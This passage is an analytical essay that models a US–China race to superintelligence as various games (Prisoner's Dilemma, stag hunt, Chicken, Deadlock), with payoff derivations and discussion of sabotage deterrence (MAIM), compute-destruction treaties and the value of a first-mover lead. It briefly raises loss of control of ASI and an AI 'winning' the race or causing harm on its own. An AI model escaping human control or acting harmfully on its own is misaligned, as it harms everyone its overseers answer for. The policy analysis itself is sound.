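Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer restraint if the dangers had any "non-negligible" probability. That is too quick, because a large enough prize can make up for a small risk. A model by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen shows how large the risk has to be. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the essay that replies to Hunter Ash. The model uses four quantities:

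- W is the payoff for building ASI first and keeping it under control.
- L is the payoff for losing to a rival that keeps its ASI under control. It is negative.
- D is the payoff to both countries if the winner loses control. It is also negative.
- q is the chance that the winner keeps control, so 1 − q is the catastrophe probability.

Papenhausen assumes that the first ASI settles the outcome and that two racing countries have equal chances of building it. The winner takes what the loser loses, so L = −W. If neither country builds ASI, nothing changes, and both get 0. The payoffs are:

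- R = 0
- T = qW + (1 − q)D
- P = q(W + L)/2 + (1 − q)D
- S = qL + (1 − q)D

P is greater than S whenever the winner has any chance of keeping control, because an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. So a country should race if its rival does. P is also less than R, because W and L cancel and leave only the danger. What remains is the comparison between T and R. Writing |D| for the size of the catastrophe, a country gains by racing alone if

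qW > (1 − q)|D|.

Adding (1 − q)W to both sides gives W > (1 − q)(W + |D|), or

1 − q < W/(W + |D|).

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

Suppose W is 10 and D is −90, so that the threshold is 10%. The last column makes losing ten times worse.

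| One country's payoff | 5% catastrophe, L = −10 | 20% catastrophe, L = −10 | 20% catastrophe, L = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T: it alone races | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| P: both race | −4.5 | −18 | −54 |
| S: it alone holds back | −14 | −26 | −98 |

At 5%, a country whose rival has stopped gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. At 20%, it would get −10 by racing, so it holds back. Changing L doesn't affect this choice, because a country whose rival has stopped can't come second.

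A worse defeat does make it more harmful to trust a rival that cheats. In the table, S falls from −26 to −98, so a government would want much better evidence of its rival's restraint before holding back. Ash's argument is right on this point. But he also said that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%, and 50% is the threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. His fear that a rival will build in secret is a reason to demand good inspections.

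Papenhausen also answers Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cost 1 and let their owner take 2 from an unarmed rival, T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −1 and −2. But firing them at a country that can fire back is a stag hunt. In Papenhausen's example, each side gets 0 if neither fires, −2 if it fires first and suffers retaliation, −4 if both fire, and −5 if it waits and is struck. If building ASI is like firing a weapon, as Ash believes, the nuclear comparison supports the stag hunt model.

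The model also favours the stag hunt by assuming, for simplicity, that a lone builder runs the same risk of catastrophe as two countries in a race. If competition makes developers careless, the risk might be 20% in a race but only 8% for a country that builds alone and takes its time. With W at 10 and D at −90, building alone would then have an expected payoff of 2, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt. The threshold should therefore be compared with the risk that a country would run if its rival had really stopped.

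That makes published estimates hard to use. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both put the risk at 10% or more. Katja Grace reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence were built. These figures are at or above the threshold for anyone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But they concern AI as people expect it to develop, probably with several competitors rushing, and a single cautious developer might run less risk.

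### Racing without a reason to race

Grace had been making a similar argument for years without a formal model. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people coordinate all the time in easier ways than many of those worried about AI imagined. They thought slowing it down was hopeless because every country and company would have an incentive to cheat. But the whole world eats very little sand, for instance, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If AI would probably destroy whoever built it, understanding this might be enough to make people leave it alone. The sand example is closer to Harmony than to a stag hunt, because nobody wants to eat sand even when others do.

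She pointed out in Time that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice, Bob may sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint more carefully than Bob. Fear of what Bob will do is enough to make this person sprint, even with no desire to sprint for its own sake.

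Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their incentives don't favour it. Companies and governments plainly behave as if they were in a race, but she disputes the view that this proves racing is in their interest. In her example, chess champions who play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake. She also compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

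In a stag hunt, both powers may be racing without making a mistake, since each is right to race as long as the other does. Seeing them race therefore doesn't tell us whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt. A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a player has only two rational strategies, to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game. Those are roughly the two equilibria of a stag hunt.

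Some formal work gives less reason to expect the better equilibrium. Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) finds conditions under which cooperation on AGI can last, but warns that development may turn into a Prisoner's Dilemma without intervention.

### Leaders who badly want to win

The threshold rises with the value of winning, which some people consider enormous. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggested that the chance to use all the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values could outweigh the loss from everyone's death. If winning were ten times as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold would be 91%, and the race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma at almost any level of risk. The same commenter doubted that real decision-makers do this kind of arithmetic. But some people may want ASI soon for a more personal reason. Grace noted in her 2022 essay that for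 people who expect AI to bring very long lives, a delay that would hardly matter to later generations could mean dying just before the cure for ageing arrived.

Papenhausen replied that most leaders, at least in government, don't take longer life into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected leaders to start doing so at about the time they start to take extinction seriously, since both follow from the same belief about how powerful ASI would be. This seems right, so believing in superintelligence won't necessarily make leaders more cautious. An elderly leader who believed in it might expect to die if it were banned, and might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for the chance to live longer.

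The model may also undervalue restraint. It sets R at 0, as though nothing would ever come of stopping now, but a pause might lead to a safer ASI later. If a government valued that prospect at 4, with W at 10 and D at −90 as before, racing alone would pay only if the catastrophe probability were below 6%, rather than 10%. A later, safer ASI is worth a good deal to most people, though less to those who don't expect to live to see it.

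### A rival that may build anyway

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would knowingly run a 10% risk of human extinction. The United States is about to build ASI and is 90% confident that it can control it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead. A government that cares only about survival might regard Chinese ASI as a total loss whether or not China could control it. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting a 20% chance, so the United States builds even if it has no desire to win.

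This is compatible with a stag hunt, because the United States would wait if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Such a high threshold is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect. It also shows that a strong concern for survival can make restraint harder. Jervis observed that the more a state values security above everything else, the smaller the threats that will alarm it.

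The example leaves out some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe elsewhere. If an American project also had a 15% chance of starting a war as bad as defeat, its total risk would be 23.5%, and waiting would be safer. The example also treats subjection and extinction as equally bad. If extinction is instead assigned a harm of 100 and subjection a harm of 25, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm is 6.5 from waiting and 10 from building.

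People have disagreed about this last comparison since the first atomic bomb, when some physicists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some Americans said during the Cold War that they would rather be "dead than Red".

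If the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, racing is rational only for a government that thinks its rival is so likely to race that waiting is riskier. The case for racing then depends on the evidence for predictions such as "China will build it anyway." Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had inside knowledge and stood to benefit.

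## The case that the race is a game of Chicken

In Chicken, unlike in a stag hunt, a government that is sure its rival will race has good reason to stop. People who see the race this way think two countries racing to build ASI at once would be so dangerous that each would rather lose than join in, though each would prefer to race if the other stayed out.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in 1971, in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken Models in International Politics*. He thought the Prisoner's Dilemma fitted arms races, where states arm mainly because they distrust each other, and Chicken fitted many crises, where each side tries to make the other back down. In Chicken, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state can gain by announcing that it will race, because a rival that believes the announcement will back down.

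In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how someone can make such an announcement believable. A bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. Schelling asked who backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. A driver who could prove that his reverse gear was broken would have the advantage. In the usual version for Chicken, which the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda repeats, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

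### Who gives way

Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −10 in a crash. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Because both drivers face the same payoffs, the payoffs don't determine which one swerves. Reputation, a head start or one driver committing first might decide it.

If nothing settles it, there is a third equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. Each goes straight just often enough that the other does equally well either way. The probability is

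(T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)],

which here is 1/10. A driver who swerves then gets −0.1 on average, and so does one who goes straight. They crash one time in a hundred. Neither driver has made a mistake or lost his nerve when this happens. A driver who always swerved would give the other a reason never to, so some chance of a crash is part of the equilibrium. A worse crash makes both drivers more careful, but it never brings the chance to zero.

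### When a second racer adds to the danger

Chicken requires S > P. Neither the basic model of Abraham and colleagues nor Papenhausen's model can produce it, because in both a second racer does not increase the danger.

A small change to Papenhausen's model is enough to make Chicken possible. The derivation that follows extends the model and is not a published result. Let q1 be the chance that the winner keeps control of its ASI when one country races, and let q2 be the lower chance when both do. As before, losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), and both countries get 0 if neither builds ASI. The last column uses q1 = 0.95, q2 = 0.75, W = 1 and D = −10.

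| One country's payoff | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T: it alone races | q1W + (1 − q1)D | 0.45 |
| R: neither races | 0 | 0 |
| S: it alone holds back | −q1W + (1 − q1)D | −1.45 |
| P: both race | (1 − q2)D | −2.5 |

The order is T > R > S > P, which is Chicken. Two conditions have to hold for this. The first is Papenhausen's condition for racing against a rival that holds back, with q1 as the chance of control:

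q1W > (1 − q1)|D|.

Giving way must also beat joining in. A country that joins swaps certain defeat for even odds, which is worth q1W to it. But it also makes catastrophe more likely, which costs it (q1 − q2)|D|. It therefore stays out if

(q1 − q2)|D| > q1W.

Together these give a range for how bad catastrophe must be compared with how good winning is:

q1/(q1 − q2) < |D|/W < q1/(1 − q1).

The game in the example is Chicken because catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good, and that ratio falls between 4.75 and 19. Below 4.75 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a country whose rival is racing would accept the extra danger of joining in for an even chance of winning. Above 19 it is Harmony, because racing is too dangerous even for a country that races alone.

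The range for Chicken exists only if a second racer more than doubles the chance of catastrophe. In the example, the chance rises from 5% to 25%. If it rose only to 8%, no value of |D|/W would give Chicken. The game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for ratios up to 19, a stag hunt from 19 to about 32, and Harmony above that.

Fear of the rival also makes the race less likely to be a game of Chicken. If losing is more than about 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, a country in this example would rather race than stay out and let its rival win. With L at −5, S falls to −5.25 and P to −4, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Someone who dreads Chinese domination as much as Aschenbrenner does would therefore prefer to stay out only if they thought a close race was far more dangerous than this example assumes.

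Whether a second racer more than doubles the risk depends on how developers behave under pressure. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes one by Miles Brundage, who argues that rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and that companies already do so. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But she is concerned with miscalculation between governments, and does not argue that hurried developers would keep better control of their systems. Nobody has measured q1 or q2. The effect of a second racer probably also depends on how close it is, since a rival three years behind puts little pressure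 on the leader.

### Threatening the leader's project

In the models so far, a country whose rival is racing can only join in or give way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a third option, sabotaging the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state could not safely ignore a rival's bid for ASI, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

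The third option, sabotage, can defeat the strategy of throwing away the steering wheel. In the example, once the United States has committed itself to racing, China gets −1.45 by giving way and −2.5 by joining in. Suppose China could sabotage the American project with an even chance of stopping it, and that retaliation and lost trade would reduce its payoff by 0.4. Its expected loss from American ASI would fall by half, to 0.725, for a total payoff of −1.125. Sabotage would then be China's best reply, so the American commitment would provoke an attack instead of making China give way.

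If the United States expects this, it may never start racing. Its expected payoff from racing alone is now half of 0.45, minus its expected loss from the attack. If a successful attack would mean a loss of 0.6, that payoff is −0.075, and the United States does better to hold back. Much of the proposal's appeal is that it doesn't require either country to trust the other.

However, each government has to see what the other is doing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. This is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and also a likely way to lose control. Each government must then threaten something that it is able and willing to do. Hendrycks and Khoja favour an escalation ladder, a series of steps from limited interference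 to much more serious attacks, so that the other side has several chances to back down. Finally, each must believe that the other would carry out its threat, but would leave it alone if it stayed within the limits.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, neither side attacks because the other could still strike back, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it, since a project that is likely to fail is a poor investment.

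### What counts as crossing the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must know where it is. The attacker must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened loss must exceed what the racer hopes to gain, and the racer must respond to costs and benefits.

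MIRI thinks the red line is the weakest part. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and a model that becomes better at ordinary programming probably becomes better at AI research too. Once a recursion is under way, there may be too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach ASI. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

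That example shows that a vague threat can deter, but the comparison with AI is limited. Everyone notices a national blackout, while a training run that crosses a line looks much like one that doesn't, at least from outside. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, gives a clear red line as the first thing MAD depends on, and AI research has nothing as plain as a missile launch.

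MIRI also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail. MIRI would set the line for sabotage earlier, at activities that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. This would make the threat more workable, but governments would have to give up some useful AI as well.

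In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an ASI project, and attack. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to build than its American rivals. Research is also spread over many companies and sites, which gives spies more to watch. A spy who can see how close a rival is to ASI can probably also steal some of the work.

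The more a government fears defeat, the less evidence it needs before it attacks. In the earlier example, an attack lowers China's payoff by 0.4 but prevents a loss of 0.725 if the United States really is racing. China would therefore attack if it thought the chance of this was above 55%. If losing were five times as bad, an attack would prevent a loss of 2.625, and a chance of just over 15% would be enough. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it comes close to success, and so plans to attack first.

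### Whether sabotage would deter or escalate

A threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage hurts enough. In the example, suppose the United States loses 0.2 instead of 0.6 if its project is wrecked. Racing then has an expected payoff of 0.125, so the threat fails. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly objected that a country stopping its programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has stopped, so it may as well keep going. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. In role-played races to superintelligence that its analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going more slowly.

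Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when it doesn't prevent a race. A country that wants to protect its project must divert money from research to defences. If it keeps building after several warnings and refuses all inspection, its rivals learn that it is bent on dominance. Both points are reasonable, but knowing that a rival is determined doesn't give a government a safe way to stop it.

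The RAND analysts also consider the threat reckless. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. If both sides prepared to strike anyway, they would watch each other with near-paranoid suspicion. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase from the earlier commentary that Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

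Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. A state that thought a rival was about to gain total power would consider attacking even if nobody had named the practice, and a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war. On their view, agreed warnings and inspections would make attacks less likely. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the alternative is calm, but it is a weaker defence of the whole policy, because preparing to sabotage and expecting sabotage could themselves convince each government that the other means to attack. Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AI matters here as much as what AI can do. A state might attack to prevent a disarming first strike even if such a strike was technically impossible.

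### Restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the two countries would promise the opposite of MAIM by formally committing not to attack each other's AI programmes. Neither would have to rely on the promise alone, because each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to cripple. Each country would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences, and prepare to keep essential services running after an attack or accident.

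The proposal depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single breakthrough will leave one side helpless. Laboratories must still test discoveries and factories must still make things, so a lead in AI would take years to become a lead in power. He expects the more immediate danger to come from a series of smaller disasters, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system causing harm on its own.

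Resilience makes second place less bad, which reduces the temptation to attack a leader and the pressure to join a dangerous race. It also preserves a country's ability to retaliate, which Mazarr considers the true source of nuclear peace. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may take heavy protection of AI projects as a sign that a country is about to bid for dominance. Protection that makes an attack pointless also makes it harder for rivals to see what a project is doing. And if a small lead can become decisive within months, resilience may not last long enough to matter.

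In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Such preparation leaves most of the danger of losing control of AI in place. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his programme, but a country that must avoid falling behind can't spend unlimited time on it.

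### A deal that rests on mutual destruction

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a more ambitious plan that combines inspection with threats. It is a detailed scenario of what its creators think governments should do, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an account by a contributor to the project, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move these to data centres that each side could audit, and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the scenario, China agrees partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be a better outcome for it.

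The audits let each side check whether the other is cheating, and Mutually Assured Compute Destruction makes cheating unattractive. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its computing power.

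Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres in response, the United States would destroy China's, and both economies would suffer enormously. China would also fall further behind in the race. Under the plan, it would have about half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but after the destruction each country would have only its old reserves, and China's would be about a tenth of America's. Unless China's leaders were convinced that an uncontrolled race would be a disaster, they would do better to race, and the United States, knowing this, might cheat.

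The plan would also make a failure more dangerous. While governments held back software, the computing power available to run it would keep growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in a day or so. Forethought therefore leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, though it isn't sure this is safer.

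Its suggestion for making the threat credible closely follows Schelling's reasoning. Governments could program highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres of a country that broke the agreement, with no human able to hesitate. Like throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken, this would commit a government to its threat, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks deliberately exposed data centres would be dangerous even with people in charge, because a government that feared losing them might act first.

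Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, considers how the two countries would handle an ordinary disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic calls this a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and expects governments to refuse an agreement with no procedure between shouting and economic ruin. One of the scenario's creators replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. It probably would if the threat of destruction stayed in the background, but a country less dependent on AI chips than its rival could use that threat to win other kinds of disputes.

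### Racing against a rival that may not yield

In the example with payoffs of 0.45, 0, −1.45 and −2.5, and no sabotage, racing gains a country 0.45 compared with holding back if its rival holds back, and loses it 1.05 if its rival races. Racing is therefore rational only if the rival is less than 30% likely to race. When neither country can predict the other, each races 30% of the time in the random equilibrium, so both race 9% of the time. Believing that "China will build it anyway" is a reason to stay out in this game, though it would be a reason to race in a stag hunt.

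Each government would like the other to accept that argument. To persuade its rival, a government could spend so much on ASI that stopping would be humiliating, promise voters that it will win, or insist that the danger is imaginary. The last may work best, because a government that thinks the race is safe can't be frightened into leaving it. If the United States truly has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma and China has those of Chicken, China gives way. Snyder and Paul Diesing called this pairing "Called Bluff" in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977). The side that takes the danger less seriously has the advantage, even if it is wrong about the danger.

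Both sides can see this advantage and try to commit first. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls this a commitment race and notes that openness could help or hurt. Close monitoring might reveal a dangerous commitment before it became final, but it could also encourage commitments, because a side has more reason to make one when its rival is watching. An AI programme also has no clear equivalent to throwing out the steering wheel. A government can switch off a data centre after building it, so its rival may reasonably suspect a bluff and keep going.

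A government also cannot be sure which game its rival is playing. Suppose Washington convinces Beijing that it will race no matter what. If Beijing would rather lose than join a dangerous race, it gives way. If it has the preferences of a stag hunt, it races, although it would have stopped if Washington had offered to stop. And if it believes it can still wreck the American project, it may attack.

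## The case that racing is not a dilemma

A race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if both countries would be better off without it. Some people expect superintelligence to do so much good that both countries would do better racing to build it than agreeing not to, which makes the game Deadlock. Others reject the dilemma because they doubt that finishing first brings a decisive prize, and without one, neither country has much to gain by racing alone.

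### Racing because AI is worth having

The economist Tyler Cowen calls AI America's "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He expects human bottlenecks to limit the gains, with growth rising from about 2% a year to 2.5%, but over twenty years that would still make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise be. Cowen also doubts that stopping AI would make the world much safer. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of one of his essays, reports that he thinks space weapons, hypersonic missiles and lasers would pose comparable threats anyway.

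He also does not expect the loser to be crushed. In an interview for The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said the United States would not beat China and China probably would not beat the United States. He expects an American and a Chinese AI network to be the two major ones. He thinks the two countries may cooperate against terrorists and troublesome smaller powers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Second World War.

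These beliefs matter in Papenhausen's model, where W is the payoff for winning, L for losing and D for catastrophe. The basic version assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so a mutual race can never be better than mutual restraint. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out in a note that Deadlock becomes possible if losing is less bad than winning is good, for example if W is 1, L is −0.5 and D is −9.

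| One country's payoff | 2% catastrophe | 5% catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| T: it alone races | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| P: both race | 0.065 | −0.21 |
| R: neither races | 0 | 0 |
| S: it alone holds back | −0.67 | −0.93 |

At 2%, the game is Deadlock. Each country prefers an even chance of winning, with a small risk of catastrophe, to a world without ASI, so a treaty banning ASI would leave both worse off. At 5%, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country still races whatever the other does, but both would gain from a treaty that held. The game stops being Deadlock when the catastrophe probability reaches

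(W + L) / (W + L + 2|D|),

which is about 2.7% here. Above 10%, racing alone doesn't pay either, and the game becomes a stag hunt. An optimist therefore has to be very confident that ASI would be safe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and who keeps the same W and L, the limit is about 0.25%.

Even for someone optimistic about safety, the race isn't a Deadlock if losing is bad enough. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that dismissed the fear of AI killing humanity and opposed safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes its claim that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Suppose, in line with both beliefs, that ASI is perfectly safe but that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −5. With even odds, a mutual race is worth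 −2 to each country, compared with 0 for a ban, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma even without any risk of catastrophe. Someone with these beliefs should prefer a reliable ban unless they are more than 83% sure of winning.

The two countries can also face different games when one is confident of winning. Suppose L is −1, the catastrophe probability is 2%, and the United States would win a mutual race 70% of the time. The race is then worth 0.21 to the United States and −0.57 to China. The United States has the preferences of Deadlock and China has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the United States would refuse a treaty that China wanted, even if both were certain to keep it.

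A larger difficulty is that the benefits Cowen describes don't depend on ASI. He told The Long Game that AI would not change the world much within five years, because hard-to-change institutions such as governments and universities make up almost half of the American economy. The gains come from these institutions gradually learning to use AI. An agreement that banned only ASI would leave many of those gains in place, so the gains would raise R as well as P. They are a good reason not to stop AI altogether, but a much weaker reason to race to superintelligence.

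Cowen doesn't always argue from Deadlock either. The summary of his March 2026 essay on The Free Press's website says that it is tempting for the government to slow AI down, but "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." This wouldn't be unfortunate if a mutual race were better than mutual restraint. In a later essay, Cowen answered "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI. He may be right, but that wouldn't make racing better than mutual restraint.

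### Whether a faster race would be calmer

Sarah Kreps wants AI to develop quickly for a different reason. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that a faster race would shorten the uncertain approach to AGI, which she considers the most dangerous period. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

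Kreps thinks AGI could help governments understand each other. It could estimate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how sanctions would hurt the country that imposed them. If both governments used similar simulations, they might expect similar results from a threat or a military move.

Her argument lowers R in the model because a slow approach to ASI is no longer safe. If that approach carries a 3% chance of a war as bad as losing control of ASI, and D is −9, R falls from 0 to −0.27. With W at 1 and L at −0.5, the game then remains Deadlock up to a catastrophe probability of about 5.6% instead of 2.7%.

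But Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow their progress. She admits that this openness creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may fall behind. If the race were fast and secret, governments would be just as uncertain and have less time to find out the truth. The measures she suggests for making progress visible, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, could also help to verify a pause. Her case is therefore strong against slow, secret development but much weaker against restraint that both sides can check.

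She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has looked more like Brundage's forecast, with AI now writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, racing can't shorten it by much, but it can still take time away from safety work. Brundage notes that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months.

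### Whether the first builder wins anything decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether leading in AI would give a country the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* and that Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument. They argue that the leader would need a wide gap over its rivals as well as a powerful system. In their example, AI improves through numbered levels. A country with level 30 AI might overpower one with level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overpower one with level 29.

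Rivals can keep the leader's advantage small by training their own models on its outputs, stealing its model, or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Cowen told The Long Game that a big lead is hard to keep, since none of the main American companies has a model much better than the others'. He expects China to stay about a year behind.

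A lead in AI must also become a lead in military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of the history of general-purpose technologies, which are inventions like electricity that are used throughout an economy. Ding and Dafoe think a country is unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. It would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that slow progress in robotics may limit how fast factories can make them. So far the economic effects of AI have also lagged behind its abilities. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

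Even a much stronger army might not be enough against a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape such deterrence, a country with AGI would need to destroy its rival's weapons in a single attack that it could never fully test. Even if it had a perfect missile defence, the rival could hide small nuclear devices in the first country's cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

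Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that deterrence would hold. AI might locate missile submarines, or speed up military decisions until there was no time to use a hotline. A government that merely believed its rival could disarm it might put its own forces on hair-trigger alert. Fearon's reason for not racing is therefore that the prize is smaller than advocates of racing think, while their reason, based on nuclear weapons, is that the race is more dangerous.

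### What a smaller prize does to the payoffs

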